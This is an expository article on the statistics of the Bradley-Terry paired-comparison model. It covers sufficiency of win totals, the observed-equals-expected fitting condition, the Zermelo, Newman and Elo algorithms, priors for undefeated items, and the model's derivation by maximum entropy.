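Suppose a model gives each pair a probability p_ij that depends on the strengths of i and j, and a table of results includes three items k, l and m, where k has beaten l at least once, l has beaten m, and m has beaten k. Reversing one of each of these three results gives a second table. Item k loses a win over l but gains one over m, l loses a win over m but gains one over k, and m loses a win over k but gains one over l. Every win total stays the same, and so does the number of times each pair met.

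Apart from the terms that count orders, which don't involve the strengths, the probabilities of the two tables differ in only three factors. The first table has p_kl p_lm p_mk where the second has p_lk p_ml p_km. If win totals are sufficient, both tables have the same g, so the ratio of their probabilities can't depend on the strengths. This means that

(p_kl p_lm p_mk) / (p_lk p_ml p_km)

must be the same number for all possible strengths. When the three items are equally strong, every probability in it is 1/2 and the ratio is 1. So it is always 1, and rearranging gives

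(p_kl/p_lk) × (p_lm/p_ml) = p_km/p_mk.

This is Good's rule that odds multiply, and the strengths follow from it as before.

The added step is the comparison with equal strengths. Hamilton and colleagues set the two likelihoods equal straight away, but sufficiency alone requires only that their ratio stay constant as the strengths vary. Suppose a game's rules give k a known head start that triples its odds against l and affects no other pair. The likelihood gains a factor of 3 for each of k's wins over l, but these factors belong in h because they don't involve the strengths. Win totals are still sufficient, although the odds around the cycle now multiply to 3 instead of 1. To exclude such cases, the theorem needs one rule that covers all pairs and gives equally strong items an even chance.

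### What the proof assumes

The theorem also assumes that comparisons are independent. A judge who remembers earlier answers might avoid contradicting them and never produce a cycle. We could model such a judge by giving each ranking of three items a probability proportional to the square of the top item's strength times the strength of the second. The item ranked first has two wins and the item ranked second has one, so the win totals are sufficient. But with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the odds are 2.36 for the strongest item over the middle one, 2.36 for the middle one over the weakest, and 6.4 for the strongest over the weakest, where Good's rule would require 5.6.

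The probability that k beats l must be the same every time they meet. If k is more likely to beat l at home than away, home and away wins are different events, but a single win total for k counts them together.

The result assumes that no win probability is 0 or 1. If the stronger item always won, the win totals in a complete tournament would determine the full order and hence every result, so they would be sufficient. But the Bradley-Terry model would not hold, because no finite strengths give a win probability of 1.

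For win totals alone to be sufficient, the schedule must be fixed before the results are known. In pub pool the winner often stays on to face the next challenger, so reversing a result changes who plays next, and the number of games someone has played is a sign of strength. If the rule for choosing opponents uses only past results, the likelihood still has its usual form, but the analyst needs both the win totals and the number of times each pair met.

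The proof restricts only pairs that lie on a cycle in the schedule. Suppose A meets B ten times, B meets C ten times, and A and C never meet. If A wins 7 games in total and C wins 4, then A beat B 7 to 3 and C lost to B 4 to 6. The win totals determine the whole table of results, so they are sufficient under any model, including Thurstone's. The same is true of every schedule without cycles, so sufficiency does not single out Bradley-Terry for these schedules.

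Cycles of four or more items work the same way as cycles of three. Reversing results around cycles is enough to turn any table into any other with the same schedule and win totals. Dykstra's schedule contains a cycle through samples 1, 2 and 3 and another through samples 1, 2 and 4. Neither includes the missing pair, samples 3 and 4, so the model's probability of 0.62 for that pair also depends on assuming that the same rule applies to it.

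### Two tables with the same totals

In the following example, each pair meets ten times.

| Pair | Table 1 | Table 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 8–2 | 6–4 |
| B against C | 8–2 | 6–4 |
| A against C | 4–6 | 6–4 |
| **Win totals of A, B and C** | **12, 10, 8** | **12, 10, 8** |

Table 2 is consistent with ranking A first, B second and C third. In Table 1, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Reversing the cycle twice turns Table 1 into Table 2 without changing the win totals. The Bradley-Terry model must therefore assign the same strengths to both tables, with C last, even though C won most of its games against A in Table 1.

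Tables 1 and 2 give the same estimated strengths, but they aren't equally likely under the model. On this schedule, nine different tables have win totals of 12, 10 and 8. If the model is right, their relative probabilities depend only on how many orders of wins and losses produce each table, which is 210 × 210 × 210 for Table 2 and 45 × 45 × 210 for Table 1. Given the totals, Table 2 has a probability of 40 per cent and Table 1 has 1.8 per cent, whatever the strengths. A cycle in the same direction as Table 1's and at least as strong would occur less than 2 per cent of the time.

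An analyst can therefore use the details that the win totals omit to test the model. An analyst who accepts the model can ignore the cycle in Table 1, but the cycle is also a fairly good reason not to accept it.

### The case for counting wins

Most organisers of round-robin tournaments, in which every pair meets equally often, rank the players by wins. In 1980 Ariel Rubinstein showed that, when each pair meets once and there are no draws, only ranking by wins satisfies three axioms. *Theory of Side-Choosing Games to Create and Disseminate Knowledge* (Abdelmeged, Xu and colleagues, 2015) summarises them as anonymity, positive responsiveness and independence of irrelevant matches. Anonymity means that players' names don't affect the ranking. Positive responsiveness means that a player who turns a loss into a win moves ahead of anyone who was level with them. Independence of irrelevant matches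 means that the relative ranking of two players doesn't depend on matches in which neither took part.

In *שיטות דרוג* ("Ranking Methods"), an exercise for students, Rubinstein uses a slightly stronger version of responsiveness. If x is level with or above y, and x then turns one loss into a win, x must finish above y. With three players, this axiom and anonymity are enough to rank the players by wins. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Moving each name one place around the cycle gives the same tournament, so by anonymity all three must be level. Now suppose x beats z instead. x has gained a win, so x must rank above y. z must rank below y, because otherwise returning the win to z would put z above y, but it restores the cycle, where they are level. The order is therefore x, y, z, which matches their win totals. Larger tournaments also need the third axiom.

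Rubinstein's theorem doesn't involve probabilities and doesn't apply when players have different schedules. Hamilton and colleagues consider it natural to extend ranking by wins to such tournaments by keeping wins as a sufficient statistic, which leads to the Bradley-Terry model. The argument seems reasonable where people already accept that wins should decide a ranking, but the extension has to give up the third axiom, because the order of two players can depend entirely on games that neither of them played. For example, suppose X wins five games out of ten against P, and Y wins five out of ten against Q. The model makes X four times as strong as Y if P beats Q by 8 to 2, and Y four times as strong as X if Q beats P by the same score.

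In a companion paper, also from 1963, Huber showed that if every pair meets equally often and the Bradley-Terry model is correct, ranking by win totals has the lowest expected loss of any method that treats the items alike. This holds for any reasonable measure of how bad each ranking error is. The result also covers other kinds of score, such as normally distributed winning margins with equal variance, where the average margin is the difference in strength and each item's total is the sum of its margins. Under some technical conditions, he also proved the converse, that outside this family of models the totals are not sufficient and ranking by them is not optimal.

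Counting wins can still be an excellent way to rank items when the Bradley-Terry model is false, if the ranking is meant to show average success. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) ranks items by their probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Its algorithm counts wins and uses the results so far to choose the next pair to compare. It finds the correct ranking with close to the smallest possible number of comparisons, and the proof requires no particular structure in the pairwise probabilities.

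### Whom an item beat

In the Bradley-Terry model, an item's estimated strength depends on how many comparisons it won and how strong its opponents were, but not on which of them it beat, even though beating a strong opponent seems more impressive than beating a weak one.

Suppose an item of unknown strength π plays one game against an opponent of strength 4 and one against an opponent of strength 1. If it beats the strong opponent and loses to the weak one, the likelihood is

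π/(π + 4) × 1/(π + 1).

If it loses to the strong opponent and beats the weak one, the likelihood is

4/(π + 4) × π/(π + 1).

The second expression is four times the first for every value of π, so both peak at π = 2. The surprising pair of results is less probable but leads to the same estimate, because losing to the weak opponent counts against the item exactly as much as beating the strong one counts in its favour. If both opponents had strength 4, one win and one loss would give an estimate of 4.

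Hamilton and colleagues use a five-team round-robin to compare this treatment with PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine. Applied to teams, PageRank models a fan who keeps switching from the current favourite to a team that has beaten it, chosen at random with probability proportional to how many times it has done so. A team's rating is the share of time the fan spends supporting it. This version leaves out the random jumps to other pages that search engines add. The table shows strengths and ratings relative to those of team E.

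| Team | Beat | Wins | Bradley-Terry | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 7.57 | 1.00 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 7.57 | 0.67 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 2.75 | 0.44 |
| D | E | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| E | A | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

PageRank ranks E joint first, even though E has the joint lowest win total. Team A's only loss was to E, so the fan always moves from A to E and spends equal time on both.

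There is a case for ranking E above D, though joint first is hard to defend for a team that lost three of its four games. E and D each won once, but E beat A, one of the two top teams, while D beat only E. In 1952 T.-H. Wei proposed weighting each win by the rating of the defeated team. The weights start as the win totals, so E scores 3 for beating A, and D scores 1 for beating E. Chess tournaments sometimes use this score, called Sonneborn-Berger, to break ties. Wei then used the new scores as weights and repeated the process. In the limit E finishes third, ahead of C and D.

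However, D beat E. Both teams lost to B and C, so the only other difference between their records is that E beat A and D lost to A. Ranking E higher means counting its win over A for more than its loss to D. In the Bradley-Terry model, the two cancel exactly. Wei's method also breaks Rubinstein's third axiom, because the value of beating A depends partly on A's games against B and C, which involved neither D nor E.

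PageRank has a more serious problem when schedules are unequal. In another example by Hamilton and colleagues, F beats G in two games out of three, as G does H, and F beats H in four out of five. When each pair meets 15 times, PageRank ranks them F, G, H. When H plays F and G 90 times each, and F and G still meet 15 times, PageRank puts H first. H wins only 48 of its 180 games, but the other teams' defeats are now mostly against H, so the fan keeps returning to it. The Bradley-Terry strengths of F, G and H are 4, 2 and 1 in both cases.

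Dividing each PageRank rating by the team's number of losses corrects this error and also gives 4, 2 and 1. In the five-team tournament, the corrected method still puts E third. Hamilton and colleagues show that its ratings approach the Bradley-Terry strengths as the number of games grows, if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, so the disagreement over E would disappear with enough games between teams that follow the model. If E really has a style that troubles A, more games would confirm it, but a single rating for E couldn't represent an advantage over only one opponent.

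### The same result for test scores

Psychometrics, the measurement of abilities, has a result closely related to Bühlmann and Huber's theorem. It concerns the Rasch model, in which a candidate of ability λ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability σ(λ − δ). This is the Bradley-Terry formula for a game between the candidate and the question. The candidate's raw score, the number of right answers, is the win total.

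The Rasch model also leads to Bradley-Terry probabilities for pairs of candidates. Hamilton and colleagues give a derivation from 1978 by David Andrich, in which candidates i and j attempt the same question and exactly one of them succeeds. With π_i = e^(λ_i) and π_j = e^(λ_j), the odds that it was i are

e^(λ_i − δ)/e^(λ_j − δ) = π_i/π_j.

The difficulty cancels, and i "wins" with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j).

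Candidates play only against questions, so the shortest cycle involves two of each. Suppose Anna answers question 1 correctly and question 2 incorrectly, while Ben does the opposite. Reversing all four results changes neither the candidates' scores nor the number of correct answers to each question. By the argument for three items, Anna's odds of success on question 1 divided by her odds on question 2 must equal the same ratio for Ben.

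Andersen (1977) proved in *Sufficient statistics and latent trait models* that if the same minimal sufficient statistic for ability works for questions of every difficulty, it must be the raw score, and the model must be of the Rasch type. Van der Linden attributes the model's other convenient statistical features to sufficiency, including practical tests of whether the model fits. Like the test for cycles in Table 1, these tests can rely on the fact that once the totals are fixed, the probabilities of the remaining details no longer depend on the unknown abilities.

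The argument over whether it matters whom an item beat also arises in testing, where it concerns which questions a candidate answered correctly. *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Counting Right Answers* contrasts the Rasch model with the two- and three-parameter models, in which the whole pattern of answers contains the information about ability. In the two-parameter model, for example, a right answer counts for more on questions that better distinguish strong candidates from weak ones, so two candidates with 30 right answers each may receive different estimates of ability.

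*Ordering Individuals with Sum Scores* (Zwitser and Maris, 2025) treats sufficiency as a matter of accountability. If an examiner reports only the number of right answers, conclusions based on that number should agree with those based on the full pattern of answers. A sufficient score meets this requirement, but only restrictive models make the score sufficient. The requirement is a good reason to design a test whose questions fit such a model, but it is not evidence that the questions on an existing test do.

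*Constant Latent Odds-Ratios Models and the Mantel-Haenszel Null Hypothesis*, by Hessen, describes a family of models for right-or-wrong answers that is wider than the Rasch model and in which the total score is sufficient. Van der Linden's claim that the Rasch model is the only one with a non-trivial sufficient statistic is therefore slightly too strong. In Hessen's family, the ratio between a candidate's odds on any two questions is the same at every level of ability. The odds are therefore a number for the question multiplied by a function of ability, which needn't be the exponential function Rasch used. Bühlmann and Huber's theorem leaves the same freedom, because it requires the odds to be a ratio of two strengths but lets a player's strength depend in any way on skill, training or age.

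## Fitting the model: observed wins equal expected wins

If the win totals contain all the information about the strengths, the maximum-likelihood strengths must depend on the results only through those totals. These strengths are the ones at which each item's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won.

### The likelihood equation

The log-likelihood given earlier is

log L = Σ_i w_i λ_i − Σ_(i<j) m_ij log(e^(λ_i) + e^(λ_j)).

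At its peak, the derivative with respect to each log-strength is zero. The first sum contributes w_i. In the second sum, only the pairs that include item i depend on λ_i, and the derivative of log(e^(λ_i) + e^(λ_j)) is e^(λ_i)/(e^(λ_i) + e^(λ_j)), which is p_ij. So, for every item i,

w_i = Σ_j m_ij p_ij.

The right side is the expected number of wins. If the items replayed the same schedule many times with the fitted probabilities, item i would win an average of w_i comparisons each time. Hamilton and colleagues call this equality the retrodictive criterion because it concerns past results. They also use it as a constraint in deriving the model from maximum entropy.

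In Dykstra's taste test, Bradley's strengths give sample 1 an expected 24.1 wins over sample 2, 17.3 over sample 3 and 24.5 over sample 4. The observed numbers were 28, 15 and 23. All three differ from the expected values, but the totals, 65.9 expected and 66 observed, agree apart from rounding.

The log-likelihood is concave in the log-strengths, so any strengths that satisfy the condition maximise the likelihood. Richer versions of the model have more conditions of the same kind. Butler and Whelan (2000) explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that if the model includes a parameter for home advantage, the expected number of home wins must also equal the observed number.

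### Totals that match and pairs that don't

In the earlier example with ten comparisons per pair, A, B and C won 12, 10 and 8 times. B won exactly half of its comparisons, so we can set its log-strength to 0 and look for a solution with A at x and C at −x. A's total then requires

10σ(x) + 10σ(2x) = 12,

which gives x ≈ 0.272. A beats B with probability 0.567, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 0.633. The expected totals are 5.67 + 6.33 = 12 for A, 4.33 + 5.67 = 10 for B and 4.33 + 3.67 = 8 for C.

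| Pair | Table 1 | Table 2 | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 8–2 | 6–4 | 5.7–4.3 |
| B against C | 8–2 | 6–4 | 5.7–4.3 |
| A against C | 4–6 | 6–4 | 6.3–3.7 |

The model fits Table 2 closely. In Table 1 it makes A the favourite against C, although A won only 40 per cent of those games. In both cases the fitting procedure forces all three expected win totals to equal the observed totals exactly, so their agreement is no evidence that the model is right.

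A test of fit must instead use the results for individual pairs. The earlier calculation for Table 1, which put the chance of a cycle this strong below 2 per cent, was such a test.

### When the fitted order is the order of wins

The condition gives a short proof of Zermelo's result that in a complete tournament the strengths put the players in the order of their win totals. Suppose every pair meets m times. Define

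S(t) = m Σ_j σ(t − λ_j),

where the sum runs over all items. At t = λ_i, the terms for the other items add up to i's expected wins, and the term for i itself is mσ(0) = m/2. Since expected wins equal observed wins, S(λ_i) = w_i + m/2. The function S is the same for every item and always increases with t, so the item with more wins must have the higher log-strength, and items with equal totals must have equal strengths.

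With an unequal schedule, each item has its own version of S and the argument fails. Suppose Q beats R by 20 games to 10, R beats S by 10 to 5, and S beats T by 20 to 10, with no other games. The odds are 2 to 1 in each pair, so strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 reproduce every result.

| Player | Games | Wins | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 30 | 20 | 8 |
| R | 45 | 20 | 4 |
| S | 45 | 25 | 2 |
| T | 30 | 10 | 1 |

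S has the most wins but only the third-highest strength. R and S played 45 games each, so ranking by win rate would still put S above R, even though R won two-thirds of the games between them. S won most of its games against T, the weakest player, while R played mostly against Q, the strongest.

### Zermelo's iteration

The unknown strengths appear on both sides of the condition. Zermelo rearranged it to

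π_i = w_i / Σ_j [m_ij/(π_i + π_j)].

He started from a guess, put it into the right side to get new strengths, and repeated the process. Each step multiplies an item's strength by the ratio of its observed wins to its expected wins, so an item that won more often than predicted becomes stronger.

In the example, A, B and C each start with a strength of 1, which gives each of them 10 expected wins. A won 12, so its strength becomes 12/10 = 1.2. B stays at 1 and C falls to 0.8. With these strengths, A's expected total is 10 × 1.2/2.2 + 10 × 1.2/2 = 11.45, which is still too low, so the next step raises its strength to 1.2 × 12/11.45 = 1.257. After enough steps, the ratio of A's strength to C's settles at 1.72.

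*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) explains why this works. The terms −log(π_i + π_j) make the log-likelihood awkward to maximise because each involves two items. Hunter replaces each one with its tangent at the current strengths. The tangent never rises above the curve, so the new function is never greater than the log-likelihood, and the two are equal at the current strengths. Any step from there that raises the new function must therefore also raise the log-likelihood. The new function has separate terms for each strength, and maximising it over each strength separately gives Zermelo's formula.

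Hunter calls such procedures MM algorithms, for minorisation–maximisation, and uses the same method to fit models with ties, home advantage or comparisons of more than two items. Even if the likelihood keeps rising, the strengths converge only if it has a maximum.

### Newman's faster version

Zermelo's iteration is reliable but often slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same equation differently:

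π_i = Σ_j [c_ij π_j/(π_i + π_j)] / Σ_j [c_ji/(π_i + π_j)].

Using this formula as an update multiplies item i's strength by

Σ_j c_ij p_ji / Σ_j c_ji p_ij.

Each win counts in proportion to the probability that i would have lost, and each loss in proportion to the probability that i would have won. When the two sums are equal, adding Σ_j c_ij p_ij to both gives w_i = Σ_j m_ij p_ij again. The update uses the results of each pair, so Tables 1 and 2 give different intermediate values but the same final strengths.

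For Table 2, if we start from equal strengths and update A, B and C in turn, Zermelo's method gives a ratio of A's strength to C's of 1.41 after one round and 1.60 after two. Newman's method gives 1.66 and 1.73, close to the final 1.72. The difference was much larger in simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, where Zermelo's method took about 1,270 rounds to bring every player's probability of beating an average player within a millionth of its final value, and Newman's took 12. On real data, the speedup ranged from 3.4 times for American football to 41 times for a survey in which people judged which of two photographed faces was older. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) reports speedups of roughly 5 to 400 times from a similar method for contests with more than two competitors.

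Newman updates one item at a time, so that each update uses the latest values of the others. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that most of the method's speed comes from updating sequentially, and that Newman's formula may never converge if all items are updated at once. For example, if the first of two players has won two of their three games, the formula sets the first player's strength to twice the second's and the second's to half the first's. Starting from equal strengths, updating the first player alone immediately gives the correct ratio of 2. Updating both together gives a ratio that alternates between 4 and 1 forever. Zermelo's method is slower but converges either way.

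### Elo ratings

The Elo system in chess has no separate fitting stage. It updates two players' ratings after each game. On the log-strength scale, the rule for player i is

λ_i ← λ_i + K(s − p_ij),

where s is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that controls the size of the change. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

For a single game, the log-likelihood is log p_ij if i wins and log(1 − p_ij) if i loses. Its derivative with respect to λ_i is s − p_ij, where s is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Adding these derivatives over all of i's games gives w_i − Σ_j m_ij p_ij, the gap between observed and expected wins. An Elo update is a small step towards closing that gap, based on one game. This is stochastic gradient ascent, and *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) derives the Elo rule this way, with K as the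 step size.

Chess ratings use a scale on which a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. A player rated 100 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.64. If K is 20 points, a win adds 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 points and a loss subtracts 20 × 0.64 = 12.8. If the player wins 64 per cent of such games, these gains and losses cancel on average.

Since K stays fixed, the ratings keep fluctuating and depend on the order of the games. Suppose two players with equal ratings play each other twice and win one game each. The first winner gains 10 points, which makes them a slight favourite, and then loses 10.6 points in the second game. The winner of the second game finishes about a point ahead, whereas the Bradley-Terry model would rate the two equally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers both methods for ranking AI models, therefore favours fitting the Bradley-Terry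 model when the full record is available. Elo is convenient when results keep arriving. Olesker-Taylor (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, shows that Elo learns the strengths at a competitive rate if the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

According to *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025), David Aldous proved in 2017 that Elo ratings have a stable long-run distribution even if the model is wrong. In the long run, a player's average rating change must be zero, so actual and predicted scores agree on average. As with Table 1, this agreement does not show whether the predictions are right for particular opponents.

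The difference between actual and expected score is the correct gradient only for the logistic curve. Elo originally used the normal curve, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) points out that its gradient contains another factor, which depends on how unequal the players are. Under the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses the normal curve, maximum likelihood therefore makes each player's weighted gaps between observed and expected wins sum to zero. A gap counts about one and a half times as much in a pair with a 98 per cent favourite as in an even pair, so the fitted model generally does not reproduce the win totals.

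### When finite strengths exist

Some sets of results have no finite best-fitting strengths. At the best fit, each item's observed wins equal its expected wins, so the totals for any group of items are also equal. Each comparison within the group adds one to both totals, so the group's observed wins against outsiders must equal its expected wins against them. If the group won every comparison with outsiders, its probability of winning each one would have to be 1, which no finite strengths can produce.

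Ford's condition excludes this by requiring that, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. With three items, it is enough that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

The condition is also sufficient. If the log-strengths spread out without limit, some group of items moves infinitely far above the rest. By the condition, an item outside that group has beaten a member of it at least once. The probability of that result falls towards zero, and so does the likelihood. The maximum must therefore lie at finite log-strengths. It is unique up to the usual common factor in the strengths, because the log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction that changes their ratios.

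In the five-team tournament used earlier to compare the model with PageRank, E's win over A was the only upset. If A had won that game, every team would have beaten all the teams below it. No chain of wins would then lead from a lower team to a higher one, and the best fit would give every result a probability of 1.

Butler and Whelan describe what can still be estimated when Ford's condition fails. If chains of wins connect two items in both directions, the fitted probability that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain leads only from i to j, the fitted probability that i beats j is 1. If there is no chain in either direction, the results do not determine the probability. For example, if A beat B and C in the only games played, the fitted model gives A a probability of 1 against either of them, but any probability for B against C fits equally well. Butler and Whelan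 recommend checking for such cases before fitting, since they are usually the reason a program fails to converge.

### Which win totals are attainable

In a round-robin tournament where every pair meets once, the win totals alone determine whether Ford's condition holds. Any group of k items plays k(k − 1)/2 games among its own members, and one of them wins each game. The group's combined total is therefore at least k(k − 1)/2, with equality when the group contains all the items.

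H. G. Landau proved in 1953 that any whole numbers meeting this requirement are the win totals of some tournament. John Moon extended the result in 1963, proving that any numbers meeting the requirement, whole or not, are the expected win totals for some set of pairwise probabilities (Thörnblad, 2016, *Another Proof of Moon's Theorem on Generalised Tournament Score Sequences*).

These probabilities could follow any pattern, including strong cycles. But *To stay discovered* (Aldous and Kolesnik, 2018) connects Moon's theorem with Harry Joe's 1988 result that the Bradley-Terry model can produce essentially all the same totals. If every smaller group's total is strictly greater than its minimum, some finite strengths match all the totals exactly. If a group has only its minimum, its members never beat an outsider, so Ford's condition fails. The model can then approach the totals only as some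 strengths grow without limit.

Dividing the totals 12, 10 and 8 by the ten meetings of each pair gives 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The lowest is above 0 and the lowest two add up to 1.8, which is more than 1, so finite strengths exist. The five teams above had totals of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which also pass this test. If A had beaten E, the totals would have been 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which fail because every group at the bottom of the table has exactly its minimum.

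The win totals of a round-robin are therefore never evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, whatever process produced them. Aldous and Kolesnik show that a model based on the Cauchy distribution, whose curve approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly than the Bradley-Terry curve, can also match almost every attainable list of totals.

### Undefeated items, priors and penalties

Ford's condition most often fails because an item has won every comparison. Suppose a newcomer wins three games against an opponent of strength 1. If the newcomer's strength is π, the likelihood is (π/(π + 1))³, which is 0.75 at π = 10, 0.97 at π = 100 and 0.997 at π = 1,000. It keeps rising as π grows and has no maximum. Zermelo's iteration increases the strength at every step without end, while Newman's has a zero in the denominator and gives infinity at once. The same divergence can produce infinite rewards when AI developers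 train a model on human preferences.

An infinite estimate is unreasonable after three games, and the estimate would be the same after 300. Analysts sometimes remove the items that cause the problem. Newman, for example, left out three of 66 vervet monkeys and ranked the rest from records of their conflicts. This makes the calculation possible but gives no estimate for the omitted animals.

The alternative is to add information about which strengths are plausible. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution for the parameters before the results are in. Newman argues that maximum likelihood amounts to a uniform prior on the log-strengths, which puts almost all its weight on enormous values. He instead assumes that an item's probability of beating an average opponent, one of strength 1, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. On the log-strength scale, this gives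 the logistic prior, with density

π/(π + 1)² = π/(π + 1) × 1/(π + 1).

The right side is the probability of one win and one loss against an average opponent, so the prior has the same effect as adding two fictitious games to each item's record, as Whelan observed in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (2017). Since every item now has a win and a loss against the same fictitious opponent, Ford's condition always holds. If the newcomer's opponent has strength 1, the newcomer's record becomes four wins and one loss, and its estimated strength is 4. After 30 straight wins, the estimate would be 31.

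Observed wins then equal expected wins over the enlarged record, so the two no longer match exactly over the real comparisons alone. In the example with A, B and C, the log-strengths shrink from ±0.272 to ±0.254, and A's expected number of real wins falls from 12 to 11.87.

A penalty does much the same. Instead of maximising log L, the analyst maximises log L minus (κ/2) Σ_i λ_i², where κ is a positive number that controls how strongly large log-strengths count against the fit. Differentiating gives

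w_i − Σ_j m_ij p_ij = κλ_i.

With the penalty, items above the middle of the scale win more often than the model predicts, and items below it win less often. The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. With κ = 1 and the opponent's log-strength fixed at 0, the newcomer with three wins has an estimated log-strength of 0.88 and a 71 per cent chance of winning the next game, compared with 80 per cent under Newman's prior. Both figures are plausible, and three games are too few to show which is better. For an item with few comparisons, and especially an undefeated one, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of prior or penalty.

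### Should expected wins equal observed wins?

Hamilton and colleagues quote Michael Stob's defence of the condition, which summarises an argument by Jech. Stob asked what it could mean to claim, from the results alone, that a team should have expected more wins than it got. Hamilton and colleagues find this intuitive but object that it overlooks the bias that can arise from limited observations.

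The objection is strong if the strengths are meant to describe the players' underlying ability. Suppose two equally good players meet three times. One of them must win at least twice, so the fitted odds are 2 to 1 if the score is 2–1 and infinite if it is 3–0, which happens a quarter of the time. No possible result gives the correct odds of 1 to 1. Over many repetitions, a player's average win total would equal the true expected total, but any single total also includes luck, and matching it exactly means counting that luck as strength. In the example above, A's 12 wins out of 20 have a standard deviation of about 2.2 under the fitted model, so A could easily be no better than B.

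Stob's argument explicitly concerns the results alone. We know from experience of other players that the newcomer with three wins isn't certain to win the next game, and a prior is a way to use that experience. An organiser who has to rank teams at the end of a season may have good reason to leave the prior out, because most people would think it unfair to mark down a team's results on the grounds that successful teams are usually lucky.

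David Firth gives a more constructive defence for this purpose, which Hamilton and colleagues also describe. One natural rating for a team is its average probability of beating each of the others, p̄_i. Another is wins divided by games played, adjusted for the strength of the opponents. Firth makes the adjustment by counting a game against j as p_ij/p̄_i games, so a game that i is unlikely to win counts for less than one. Setting the two ratings equal gives

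w_i / (Σ_j m_ij p_ij/p̄_i) = p̄_i,

and p̄_i cancels to leave the observed-equals-expected condition. In the taste test, sample 1's average probability of winning is 0.308. Its 251 comparisons count as only about 214 because of the strong opposition, and 66 wins out of 214 is again 0.308, compared with 0.263 before the adjustment.

Firth's argument justifies the condition as a fair way to adjust a record for an unequal schedule, but it doesn't show that the resulting probabilities are good forecasts. A model fitted with a prior or penalty will usually forecast better than one that matches the observed totals exactly, especially when there are few comparisons per item.

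## The model as the maximum-entropy distribution for given win totals

Many tables of probabilities satisfy the observed-equals-expected condition. If each pair is compared ten times and A, B and C win 12, 10 and 8 comparisons, the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C could be 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 (Table 1) or 0.6 each (Table 2). Both sets give the right expected totals. When every pair of n items meets equally often, Guo, Juillet and Tang (2025), in *The soccer model, stochastic ordering and martingale transport*, count (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 numbers that remain free after the totals are fixed. Good's rule imposes the same number of independent conditions.

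In the previous section, maximum likelihood picked out a single table of probabilities because we had assumed the Bradley-Terry formula. R. J. Henery in 1986 and Harry Joe in 1988 didn't assume the formula. They looked for the table with the most entropy among all those whose expected win totals matched the given ones, and found that it was the Bradley-Terry table. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Joe seems not to have known of Henery's paper but gave the more complete treatment.

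### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in his theory of communication. If a result has probability p, its surprise is −log p, which is zero for a certain result and grows as the result becomes less likely. The entropy of a comparison is its average surprise,

h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. An even comparison has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the highest possible. The entropy falls to 0.500 when one item wins four times in five, to 0.056 when it wins 99 times in 100, and to zero when it always wins. The entropies of independent comparisons add, so three even ones have a total entropy of 2.079 nats.

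Often we know a few facts about a distribution, such as its average, and many distributions fit them. The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed choosing the one with the most entropy, which he called "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". If we know nothing at all, this rule gives every outcome the same probability, which *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* describes as the least prejudiced choice in Jaynes's view.

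In physics, given only the average energy of a system, the maximum-entropy principle leads to the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. Hamilton and colleagues quote Good's 1963 remark that this success alone would be reason enough to examine the principle's consequences for statistics. In Henery and Joe's problem, the items' expected win totals replace the average energy.

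### From win totals to log-strengths

With three items, we can find the maximum by moving around a cycle. Suppose each pair meets equally often, and we raise the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same small amount. Each item gains as many expected wins against one opponent as it loses against the other, so the expected totals stay the same. The slope of h is log((1 − p)/p), so the entropy stops changing when

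log(p_BA/p_AB) + log(p_CB/p_BC) + log(p_AC/p_CA) = 0.

This is the product rule, which also follows if the win totals are sufficient.

For any number of items and any schedule, the problem is to maximise

H = Σ_(i<j) m_ij h(p_ij)

subject to Σ_j m_ij p_ij = w_i for every item i. Lagrange's method attaches an unknown number λ_i, called a multiplier, to each condition and looks for a stationary point of

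H + Σ_i λ_i (Σ_j m_ij p_ij − w_i).

The probability p_ij appears in three places: in the entropy, in the condition for i, and in the condition for j, where p_ji is 1 − p_ij. Setting the derivative to zero gives

m_ij [log((1 − p_ij)/p_ij) + λ_i − λ_j] = 0,

so for every pair that meets, log(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)) = λ_i − λ_j. This is the Bradley-Terry model, and the multipliers are the log-strengths. Hamilton and colleagues subtract the conditions instead of adding them, so their multipliers have the opposite sign and the strengths are π_i = exp(−η_i).

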